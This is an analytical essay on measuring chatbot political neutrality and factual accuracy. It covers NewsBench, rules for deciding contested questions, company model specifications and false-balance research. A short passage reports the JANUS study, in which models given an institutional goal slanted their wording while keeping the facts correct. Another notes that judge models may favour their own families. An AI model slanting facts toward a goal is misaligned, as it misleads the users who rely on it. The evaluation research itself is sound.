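Many of the errors were in small details. On finance and markets, where 43% of Claude's answers and 37% of Grok's failed, the mistakes included share prices off by a few dollars and dates off by a day. The accuracy score therefore depends much more on care with details than on how a chatbot handles politically disputed facts. However, when comparing childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all made errors that made the United States look more unusual than it is. Errors like these can be a form of slant because they all point the same way.

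Most coverage of the launch led with a figure that combines the measures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So at least 54% contained no factual error and failed only on bias or choice of sources.

### What four models can show

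A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same items, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Gemini ranks first for neutrality and second for accuracy, Claude second and third, GPT-5.5 third and first, and Grok fourth on both. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4 and 0:

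1 − 6 × 6 ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.4

This modest positive correlation is very weak evidence that the two scores are positively related. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those would give a correlation of 0.4 or more. Two unrelated scores would therefore produce a result at least this high more than a third of the time.

The correlation also depends on small differences in score. Gemini scored 0.8 points higher than Claude on neutrality, and Claude scored 1.8 points higher than Grok on accuracy. A different sample of prompts could easily have reversed both results, and the correlation would then have been −0.4.

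Even a reliable correlation across models wouldn't show whether neutral answers tend to be accurate. Claude failed on neutrality in 17.8% of its answers and on accuracy in 41.1%. If these failures were unrelated, about 7.3% of its answers would have failed on both. A higher figure would suggest that slanted answers tend to be less accurate, and a lower one that Claude sometimes gives up accuracy to be neutral. The published tables give only each model's totals, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 17.8%. Forum AI could calculate it, since it has both verdicts on every answer.

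### Longer answers fail more often

An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If 3% of a model's claims are false and the errors occur independently, an answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance. Each claim may also be less reliable in a longer answer. Min and colleagues found that the models of 2023 made more errors in the later parts of their answers.

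This matters for NewsBench because Grok's answers averaged 19 claims and Gemini's fewer than 12. Grok had the lowest pass rate, but a larger share of Claude's claims were false. Ranking the models by their share of false claims moves Claude from third to last and lowers the correlation with neutrality from 0.4 to 0.

Padding an answer with safe facts, such as the dates of past elections, lowers its error rate (the share of its claims that are false) without making it any more useful. Adding ten such facts to an answer with one false claim out of ten cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. The error rate is still better than the pass rate for judging how far to trust any one sentence, but the pass rate suits a reader who wants to know whether an answer is free of errors.

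Answers that say little can score well on neutrality, as they can in ratings of perceived slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two kinds. One is "encyclopedia prose", meaning short, generic text with almost no substance. The other is a long list of facts about both sides that ends with a remark such as "X remains a significant debate" without weighing them up. Both kinds would also do well on a claim-by-claim accuracy check. If some models write emptier answers than others, neutrality and accuracy scores could therefore rise together even if the two qualities were unrelated. In NewsBench, Gemini made the fewest claims and had the highest neutrality score, while Grok made the most claims and had the lowest, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

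### Experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth

In NewsBench, experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral than about whether a claim was true. On answers held back for testing, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for neutrality and 0.39 for accuracy. Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value, so the accuracy standard falls well short. Their own paper left accuracy out because that standard was at an earlier stage of validation.

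Wilde and colleagues looked at the experts' written reasons and found that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could know exactly what governments have said and still disagree about whether enough of them have said this to count as "most states".

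The neutrality experts had more detailed instructions, with named rules and examples of passes and failures. That probably helped them agree, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different rules.

Disagreement on this scale can also hide a real relation between two measures. A standard approximation is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

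If we treat the two alphas as rough reliabilities, even a perfect correlation between neutrality and accuracy in individual judgments would appear as a moderate one of √(0.72 × 0.39), or about 0.53. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, so this matters less when comparing whole models.

The AI judges probably make systematic errors, which don't cancel out. The accuracy judge tends to be too harsh, marking some claims as false that experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and sided with the judge, or found real ambiguity, in 60% of them. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. The other 15% will lower the accuracy score more for a model that makes many borderline claims than for one that sticks to simple facts.

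The judges may also favour models from their own families. The accuracy judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 came first for accuracy. The neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 came a close second for neutrality. A model may be more likely to accept a claim it would have made itself, or to rate its own style as neutral. The researchers checked the judges against experts on answers from several companies' models, but they didn't report the agreement separately for each company. Favouritism is unlikely to explain all of the 32-point gap in accuracy, but it could exaggerate the contrast between GPT-5.5 and Claude, which is the clearest sign that the two scores diverge. Rerunning the test with the judges swapped would show the size of this effect.

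### True claims can add up to a slanted answer

NewsBench's fact-checkers call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Ambiguous claims, and claims on which experts legitimately disagree, count as true. This keeps chatbots from losing accuracy points over open questions, but it also lets one-sided answers pass. For example, an answer could state that a large minimum wage increase eliminates many jobs, or that it eliminates hardly any, and pass either way under the written rule. An answer that cited only the studies that found job losses would pass too. Only the neutrality judging provides grounds for marking these answers down.

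*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this kind of slant by holding the facts constant. Each of its 160 scenarios described a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the facts twice, once when asked for a neutral summary and once when given a role in an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers.

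When the models had a goal, they moved favourable facts forward and changed the wording, but rarely left facts out. The researchers scored the wording of each fact as +1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Giving the models a goal raised the average score by 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.30 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek v4. One example of favourable wording is describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The number is correct, so the description would pass a claim-by-claim check.

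An instruction produced the slant in these experiments, and only one of the eight subject areas was public policy. The study therefore shows that an accuracy score can miss this kind of slant, but not how often it occurs in chatbots' ordinary political answers.

Splitting an answer into claims can remove what made it misleading or fair. Suppose an answer says that emissions fell after a country introduced a carbon tax, but mainly because of a recession. If the extractor keeps only "emissions fell after the country introduced a carbon tax", the claim is true but omits the recession. NewsBench's filter is meant to reject claims that lose meaning like this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split. It also notes that even a split that preserves the truth may lose what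 the original implied.

### The two scores overlap by design

NewsBench's neutrality score includes some judgments about facts. A chatbot has to correct a false premise to count as neutral, and the judge has to know that the premise is false. Goldfarb and colleagues also list false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a neutrality failure. An answer that gave the sun and human activity equal credit for global warming should therefore fail on neutrality.

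A neutrality score can catch some misleading answers that an accuracy score misses. Suppose a user asks why scientists ignore the sun's role in global warming. A chatbot could reply with true statements about sunspots and solar cycles but never mention that scientists have measured the sun's output and ruled it out as the main cause. Every claim would pass an accuracy check, but the answer should fail on neutrality because it leaves the false premise uncorrected.

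The overlap in what the two scores measure makes their correlation harder to interpret. It should raise the correlation, so a result near zero could hide a negative relation between accuracy and the rest of what the neutrality score measures. Separating the overlap from the rest would require neutrality results for each type of prompt. For example, GPT-5.5's low neutrality score would be compatible with excellent handling of facts if it lost most of its points on questions about values, but would directly conflict with its accuracy score if it lost them on false premises.

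Outsiders can't work this out, because the complete flowcharts are proprietary. Forum AI also keeps its prompts private so that companies can't train their models to pass the test. That is a sensible precaution, given the doubts about whether Anthropic's public prompts have affected its scores, but it means that readers have to trust Forum AI's sorting of the prompts. (How evaluators should decide which questions deserve more than one side is a dispute of its own.)

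### Other studies that score the same answers on both

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is a larger human study that covers far more than US politics. In it, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the spring 2025 free versions of four assistants, which are now out of date.

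The journalists rated each answer's accuracy and whether it "editorialised", meaning that it added words that implied an opinion and weren't in the broadcaster's article. Editorialising is narrower than neutrality, but it is a form of slant. The percentages below come from the study's published counts, and those for editorialising cover only answers that used the broadcaster's content.

| Assistant | Significant accuracy problems | Significant editorialising | Any accuracy problems | Any editorialising |
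|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13.9% | 11.5% | 50.1% | 29.5% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 6.7% | 45.7% | 20.6% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 3.4% | 45.3% | 13.7% |
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 3.7% | 51.5% | 17.7% |

Gemini had the fewest significant problems with accuracy but the largest number with editorialising. Across the four assistants, the rank correlation between doing well on accuracy and doing well on editorialising is −0.8 when only significant problems are counted, which suggests a strong trade-off, but +0.4 when minor problems are included. The journalists also rated whether answers gave enough context and relevant perspectives, which is closer to viewpoint balance. The correlation between significant problems on that measure and significant accuracy problems is 0. Neutrality and accuracy can therefore appear to conflict, go together or be unrelated in the same set of answers, depending on how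 neutrality is measured and whether minor problems are counted.

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single LLM grader, Qwen-3-32B, to score political summaries on both neutrality and accuracy. Its factual alignment score measures only whether a summary adds details that weren't in the original text, so a summary that faithfully repeated a false claim could still score well. Because the same grader gives both scores, a good impression on one quality may raise the score on the other. NewsBench avoids this risk by using separate judges.

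In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score eight chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. The topics came from 15 countries, not including the United States. Neutrality meant avoiding partisan or campaigning language, and balance meant including the relevant sides and treating them fairly. Country averages for neutrality ranged from 3.75 to 4.69, while those for balance were as low as 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India.

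The answers about Romania's health system show how an answer can use neutral language, get its facts right and still leave out much of what matters. The chatbots correctly described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments. They mostly left out the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases that have shaped public distrust of the system, and a claim-by-claim check would not penalise these omissions.

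Dragomir and colleagues don't give separate neutrality and factuality scores for each chatbot, so their results can't show whether the two are correlated. Grok had the highest overall average in their study, at 4.59, but came last on both neutrality and accuracy in NewsBench. The two studies used different chatbot versions, countries and prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Their treatment of detail may also have contributed. Dragomir and colleagues' experts valued specific dates, figures and names, and found Grok's answers among the most detailed. In NewsBench, extra correct details don't raise the score, but a wrong one can make the whole answer fail.

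## How do evaluators decide which questions deserve more than one side?

In NewsBench, the judge sorts each prompt by type before scoring the answer for neutrality. Every balance test depends on a decision like this, even when evaluators make it without saying so, by choosing which prompts to include. For example, a chatbot might answer "Do vaccines cause autism?" with a plain no and a summary of the studies. Graders following their instructions would pass this answer if they treated the question as settled, but fail it for omitting a side if they treated it as contested.

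Evaluators can go by how divided the public is, by what the evidence supports, by the political principles that citizens share, or by how many people hold each view. These rules mostly lead to the same answer on value questions such as abortion, but to different answers on false beliefs that many people hold.

### Public division

The simplest rule is that a question is contested if many people disagree about it. Stray and colleagues used a version of this rule when they picked the issues that divide Americans most, such as whether abortion should be legal. Anyone can check their choices against a poll, and the researchers don't have to judge which side is right, so their own politics have less influence on the list.

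OpenAI took many of the topics for its five-axis test from the platforms of the main US parties. Platforms show where the parties disagree, which may not be where the public disagrees, and using them gives the parties some control over the list. If a party's next platform claimed that vaccines cause autism, the topic would qualify even without new evidence.

A topic can divide people even though many questions about it have factual answers. OpenAI classes "Are young moms happy?" as a neutral prompt, and researchers can investigate it with surveys. A calmly worded conservative prompt is about the biggest costs of "an open US border with Mexico", and whether the border is open is partly a factual matter. An evaluator who marks a whole topic as contested may require two sides on questions like these.

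It is also unclear how divided people must be for a question to deserve more than one side. An even split qualifies, but evaluators could reasonably disagree about an 80–20 split. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of their prominence. That would avoid a sharp cutoff, but a question's weight would still depend on the country and the year.

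The most serious problem is that people can disagree about something the evidence has settled, or agree about something false. If nearly everyone in a country believed that sugar makes children hyperactive, a poll would show almost no division. Controlled trials have found no such effect, but a chatbot that repeated the belief would lose no points for balance. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only value questions, so somebody has to remove the factual questions first, using a different rule.

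### Evidence

Teachers also have to decide which questions to present as open, and philosophers of education have long debated how they should choose. In 1981 the British philosopher Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Michael Hand defended this "epistemic criterion" in 2008. For chatbots, a question is contested under this criterion only if people could consider all the available evidence and arguments and still reasonably disagree.

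Dearden rejected a simple headcount as the test of whether a question is controversial, because ignorant people could then make any question qualify by insisting on their answer. Hand argues from the purpose of teaching, which he takes to be helping pupils to think rationally. Pupils get the wrong idea of how strong the evidence is when a teacher presents a settled question as open, and they may accept a conclusion that the evidence doesn't require if the teacher treats an open question as settled.

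This argument applies fairly well to chatbots. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism presumably wants to know what the studies found, and an answer that suggests the link is a real possibility misreports those findings, even if it treats both sides evenly. One difference is that adults who use a chatbot haven't enrolled as pupils, and some would resent a company deciding for them which questions are closed.

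The rule also covers moral questions, because people can go against reason by relying on a bad argument as well as by ignoring evidence. Hand argued, for example, that schools should teach the moral acceptability of homosexuality as settled, because the arguments against it fail. Many religious people would reject that conclusion. Evaluators who applied the rule to moral questions would have to judge arguments like these, and they might disagree.

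On factual questions, the evaluator has to judge the evidence instead. Few evaluators could review the research behind hundreds of prompts, so most would rely on expert consensus. Dearden and Hand's standard is what reason allows, so it accepts that a consensus can be wrong, but an evaluator who uses consensus as a shortcut treats it as correct. With this shortcut, a neutrality test based on their standard also uses expert consensus to sort its questions before it scores any answers.

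### Shared political principles

For value questions, an evaluator could rely on principles that most citizens of a liberal democracy share, such as equal rights, free speech and the rule of law. A question counts as settled if these principles determine its answer. "Should the law let one person own another?" is settled because slavery is incompatible with equal rights. "Should the top rate of income tax be 40% or 50%?" is contested because people who accept all the principles can still disagree about it.

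Hand calls this the political criterion and prefers the epistemic one. For a chatbot, though, the political criterion is easier to apply, because the evaluator only has to show that a position follows from commitments most people in the society already have, rather than prove it correct. Fisher and colleagues did something similar in their trial when they called for direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

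It is hard to decide how much the principles settle. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the death penalty, while many US states keep it, so an evaluator in Brussels and one in Texas could sort the same question differently. On abortion, both sides appeal to shared principles, one to a woman's freedom and the other to a right to life. The rule also depends on accepting liberal democracy, which some governments and users don't, and it can't settle factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

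### Proportional representation

An answer has limited space, so an evaluator could treat it like a committee with a fixed number of seats. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, developed a rule for this called justified representation. Computer scientists have since applied the idea to sets of statements written by language models. In a simplified form, if an answer has places for k positions, any like-minded group of at least 1/k of the population gets one:

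a group gets a place if (people in the group ÷ people in the population) ≥ 1/k

With five places, for example, any group of at least 20% gets one. This stops a majority from filling every place, and it works for questions with more than two sides. It is also attractive for questions about values because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion of each view.

The rule's weakness on factual questions is that changing the number of places can let a belief in even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose 30% of people believe that vaccines cause autism. With three places, a group needs 33% to claim one, so the answer can leave the belief out. With four places, the threshold falls to 25% and the belief gets in. In general, a view held by a share p of the population gets in once the number of places, k, reaches 1/p, rounded up. A belief held by 10% would need ten places.

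A different threshold only moves the problem to a different number of places. Many elections by single transferable vote require just over 1/(k + 1) of the votes to win one of k seats. Under that rule, the 30% would not get a place if there were two, which would require just over 33%, but would get one if there were three, which would require just over 25%.

Which views qualify also depends on how the evaluator groups people. If the 30% consisted of 18% who blame one particular vaccine and 12% who blame the number of injections, neither group would reach 25%. On defunding the police, the groups used in OvertonScore averaged three or four people out of about 60, so a typical group's view would qualify only if the answer had room for 15 to 20 views.

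The rule can also exclude a true view. If 80% of a population held the false belief, the 20% who held the true one would get a place only in an answer with at least five places.

Stray and colleagues mention a more modest use of proportion in a footnote, where they note that some people may prefer approval scores proportional to the size of each side over equal approval. Proportional scoring would change what counts as a balanced answer to a contested question, but not which questions are contested.

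### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has different instructions for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context, including laws and different cultural views, without taking a stance. But when a question is about fundamental human rights violations, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong.

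That exception is a version of the shared-principles rule, but other examples in the Spec go beyond it. One user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Another demands a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. The correct answer to both is yes, and for the second, OpenAI marks both "no" and a speech about complexity as violations. OpenAI's general instruction is to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. This is close to Dearden's rule because it depends on whether a reasonable case exists, not on how many people would make it.

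When a question has several sides, OpenAI says the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A claim can be widely accepted but poorly supported, or the reverse, and OpenAI doesn't specify how to combine the two measures. Suppose 30% of the public accepts a claim that, given the evidence, has a 1% chance of being true. Averaging the two figures would give the claim about 46 words of a 300-word answer. Multiplying the two figures for each side and dividing the words in proportion to the results would give it about one word. The two measures would mostly agree if "acceptance" meant acceptance by specialists, but OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

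According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for deciding which questions deserve more than one side, because a contested question can contain a false premise that is not itself contested.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment and less on lists of examples. On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, and to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". It also considers it dishonest to give a deliberately noncommittal answer to avoid controversy or placate the user, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". Claude therefore shouldn't present a settled question as open for either reason.

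Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't make consensus the final authority on facts. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. In November 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Under Anthropic's wording, that edit doesn't reopen the question because it added no new evidence, though it would if official statements decided which questions were open. One risk is that a model too confident in its own reading of the evidence could disagree with officials who are right.

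OpenAI's asymmetric coverage axis applies where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Evaluators therefore have to judge the merits of each viewpoint, and OpenAI doesn't define "legitimate". Anthropic's short definition depends on whether a consensus exists, which an evaluator can investigate with a survey. That makes it easier to apply, but only after somebody decides whose consensus counts. Specialists are the obvious choice for empirical matters. For moral ones, it could be the public, moral philosophers or the people of one country.

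This choice affects whether the morality of eating meat counts as a contested question. Most people eat meat and think it is permissible, so a survey of the public might find near-consensus. A survey of moral philosophers would find disagreement, because many of them argue that it is wrong. Under OpenAI's wording, the question is probably contested whoever is surveyed, because there are serious arguments against eating meat.

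Anthropic also describes contested subjects as ones on which "reasonable people disagree". This is similar to Dearden's rule but looser, because Dearden's rule depends on whether the view itself is reasonable, and a reasonable person can hold an unreasonable view. Plenty of sensible, caring parents, for example, have believed that vaccines cause autism. Anthropic's training has also relied partly on a list. One of the character traits on which it has trained models since early 2024 gives abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice as examples of subjects on which Claude should avoid giving its own opinion.

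Both companies also let businesses that build on their models change the default. In OpenAI's example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so a one-sided answer is correct. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for example on a service for debate practice. An evaluator who tests such a product against the default rules would mark it down for following the business's instructions.

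### Four prompts under each rule

The table shows how the rules sort four prompts. The rows on proportional representation need poll results, so the following shares are invented:

- On vaccines, 30% of people believe they cause autism and 70% don't.
- On the minimum wage, 50% think raising it costs jobs, 40% think it doesn't, and 10% are unsure.
- On COVID-19, 60% believe it came from a laboratory accident, 25% believe it came naturally from animals, and 15% are unsure.
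- On abortion, 60% want it mostly legal and 40% want it mostly illegal.

The last two rows follow from the companies' written wording, and their models may behave differently.

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Where did COVID-19 come from? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public division | Contested, if 30% is enough | Contested | Contested | Contested |
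| Evidence (Dearden and Hand) | Settled: no | Contested | Contested | Contested, unless one side's moral arguments fail |
| Shared political principles | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Contested, since both sides appeal to shared principles |
| Proportional, three places | Only "no" gets a place | Both views | Only the laboratory accident gets a place | Both views |
| Proportional, four places | Both views | Both views | Both views | Both views |
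| OpenAI: "multiple, legitimate viewpoints" | Settled | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Anthropic: "lack of empirical or moral consensus" | Settled | Contested | Contested | Contested |

The rules differ most clearly on the vaccine prompt. Studies covering more than a million children have found no link between vaccines and autism, so the question counts as settled under the evidence rule and both companies' definitions, on any natural reading. It may not count as settled under the public division rule, and the result under proportional representation depends on the number of places.

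On the origin of COVID-19, most of the rules lead to the same verdict for different reasons. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from animals, while other scientists consider a laboratory accident plausible. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. The evidence therefore leaves the question open, although the two explanations aren't necessarily equally likely and not every explanation qualifies. Some people have also believed that 5G phone masts caused the disease, but holding that view requires ignoring the evidence. With three places, proportional representation would guarantee a place to the laboratory accident but not to the explanation that many specialists favour.

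This prompt also shows that evaluators can misapply the evidence rule. In 2020 many scientists and journalists dismissed the idea of a laboratory accident as a conspiracy theory, so an evaluator could easily have marked the question settled. If evaluators recorded when and why they labeled each question, such mistakes would be easier to find and correct.

The minimum wage is easy to classify, because both the public and economists disagree about it. Abortion is similar, except that someone who followed Hand could conclude that the moral arguments on one side fail. Most evaluators would be reluctant to build a neutrality test on that conclusion, since the side it ruled out would have no reason to trust the results.

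No single rule handles all four prompts well. A sensible approach combines three: evidence for factual questions, shared principles for identifying which value questions are settled, and public opinion for choosing which positions to include on the rest. Both companies' documents come fairly close to this, but neither defines its terms precisely enough to ensure that two evaluators would produce the same list.

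### Splitting a mixed question

The combination works only if evaluators can tell which rule applies, and most political questions mix facts and values. One solution is to split them. The evaluator lists the smaller questions that a good answer would have to address, decides which are factual, and applies the appropriate rule to each. Even abortion, which PARETO treats as a value question, has factual parts:

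| Part of "Should abortion be legal?" | Kind of question | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a legal abortion cause serious complications for the woman? | Factual, settled | States that they are rare |
| How much do bans reduce the number of abortions? | Factual, open | Gives the range of findings and explains why they differ |
| Does a fetus have a right to life, and from when? | Value, contested | Sets out the main positions and their reasons |
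| How much should a woman's control over her own body count? | Value, contested | Sets out the main positions and their reasons |

An evaluator can then score the factual parts for accuracy and the value parts for balance.

Splitting a question also shows where people disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising a city's minimum wage would give 97,000 workers a 20% rise and cause 3,000 others to lose their jobs. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about the policy. One might support it because far more workers gain than lose, and the other might oppose it because losing a job is much worse than missing a pay rise. If a chatbot only reported that supporters expect higher wages and opponents expect job losses, a reader might think the whole dispute was about economics.

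OpenAI's own example of a good answer presents factual claims as one side's opinion. Asked whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the model says opponents "suggest" that higher taxes could discourage investment or drive money abroad. Economists have studied both claims, but the answer doesn't mention how strong the evidence is. It does end by separating economic effects from values about fairness. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, recommends separating empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". It also raises the concern that popular opinion could determine how much attention a view gets, or even what counts as true.

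### Are facts and values too entangled to split?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values are entangled. Words such as "cruel" both describe and judge, and Putnam thought nobody could fully separate the two. Science also depends on values, since researchers prefer simple and coherent theories when several fit the data. Stray and colleagues also doubt that disputes about facts are clearly separate from those about values. If these arguments are right, an evaluator who divides questions into factual and value parts may build contested values into the parts labeled factual.

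Putnam rejected the idea that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative, and that value judgments can't be reasoned about. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for particular purposes, which is all evaluators need. A preference for simple theories is a value, but it isn't partisan. A supporter and an opponent of compulsory vaccination can both compare autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and their politics won't affect the rates they find.

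A practical test is whether people on opposing sides could agree in advance on what observation would answer the question. On whether vaccines cause autism, they could agree to compare diagnosis rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. On whether the minimum wage costs jobs, they would first have to decide whether shorter hours count, but then they could look at the same employment figures. No observation would answer whether a fetus has a right to life, so that is a question of values.

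Words like "cruel" mix fact and value, so an evaluator needs to rewrite questions that use them before sorting them. "Is the government's border policy cruel?" becomes a factual question about how many people the government detains, for how long and in what conditions, and a value question about whether treating people that way is cruel. The rewrite may lose some of the original meaning, and choosing which conditions to ask about is itself a judgment. Two evaluators with different politics might choose differently, so it would help to have people from opposing sides check their choices.

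Values also affect how much evidence evaluators need before they call a question settled. Wrongly telling parents that vaccines cause autism could leave children unprotected against measles, while wrongly telling them that there is no link could expose children to harm. People who weigh those mistakes differently might demand different amounts of evidence. Those differences matter little for vaccines, because the evidence is strong enough to meet any reasonable standard. They could matter for the origin of COVID-19, where one evaluator might eventually consider the question settled while another still wanted better data.

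## What should a test reward when the evidence favours one side?

Once an evaluator has classed a question as settled or nearly settled, the grader still needs a rule for scoring answers. A chatbot asked whether humans are warming the climate could leave out the sceptics, mention them in a sentence, or give them half the answer with a warning. Newspapers faced the same choice decades before chatbots, and most research on false balance is about journalism.

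### How false balance affects readers

US newspapers once often gave false balance to global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles on the subject that four leading papers published from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones. Another 35% presented both but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to what climate scientists thought.

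Newspaper coverage has changed since then, though people still cite this result as if it were current. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in the United States and four other English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% were accurate about the causes of climate change, about 6% were falsely balanced, and 4% denied or played down the human role. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes letters and editorials and uses different categories.

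Counting articles doesn't show how they affect readers. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested this under conditions that should have made readers hard to mislead. In three studies, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics had praised half the films and disagreed about the rest. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score.

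Participants who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the others. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, with the largest in the study that required people to rate, and therefore read, each excerpt. The difference in points was small. In the first study, the average gap between praised and divisive films was 34 points out of 100 with the excerpts and 35 without them.

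The excerpts had a much larger effect on people's general impression of the critics. When Koehler asked how much the critics had agreed across all ten films, people who had read opposing excerpts gave ratings about one standard deviation lower than people who had seen only the counts. A chatbot that adds an opposing view to every answer might lead users to think that experts rarely agree, although Koehler didn't test repeated exposure of that kind.

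In another study, on economics, 402 participants each read one statement and the exact percentage of a panel of economists who agreed with it. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, which 93% of the panel accepted and 2% rejected. Adding a comment from an economist on each side made people think the panel agreed less, but mainly on the statements with strong consensus. This interaction between comments and consensus had a partial eta squared of 0.028, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained. On the strong-consensus statements, the comments also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

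Koehler didn't test any questions from natural science, and mainly measured what people thought the experts believed. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, ran three experiments on climate change and also measured people's own beliefs. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), participants read contrarian claims such as "climate change is not a problem", alone or paired with arguments from climate scientists. The claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when paired with a scientist's view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But people who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no drop, and on some measures became more convinced.

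Stating the consensus beforehand can also help. In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, this protected people from a falsely balanced article better than any other method the researchers tried. They note, however, that in an earlier study by another team, misinformation cancelled out the benefit of the consensus message.

Koehler found that people who read opposing comments alongside the exact percentages of experts on each side were somewhat misled, compared with people who saw only the percentages. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement of the consensus could offset the effect of a contrarian claim. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. A chatbot that quotes a dissenter should therefore also say how many experts agree with the dissenter, but on a settled question it may inform readers better by not quoting one.

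### Four possible scoring rules

Under equal treatment, an answer scores well if it gives both sides the same space, tone and quality of argument, whatever the evidence. The best argument for this rule is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide who is right. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters use balance as a substitute for checking claims because they lack the time and expertise. An evaluator with thousands of answers to grade is in much the same position. Equal treatment also protects minority views that turn out to be correct, such as the bacterial theory of ulcers. And it gives people on both sides some reason to trust the test, although a few readers in the PARETO study objected to any mention of their opponents' case. But when the evidence strongly favours one side, the highest-scoring answer is a falsely balanced one.

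Under the "due weight" rule in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, articles should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors. Editors can usually leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. The science writer Boyce Rensberger, quoted in *A dangerous balancing act*, described the same principle as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". The main advantage of this principle is that an evaluator doesn't have to call a question either open or settled, because the space each view should get depends on how much support it has.

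The arithmetic is awkward in a short answer:

words for a view = (share of reliable sources that support it) × (length of the answer)

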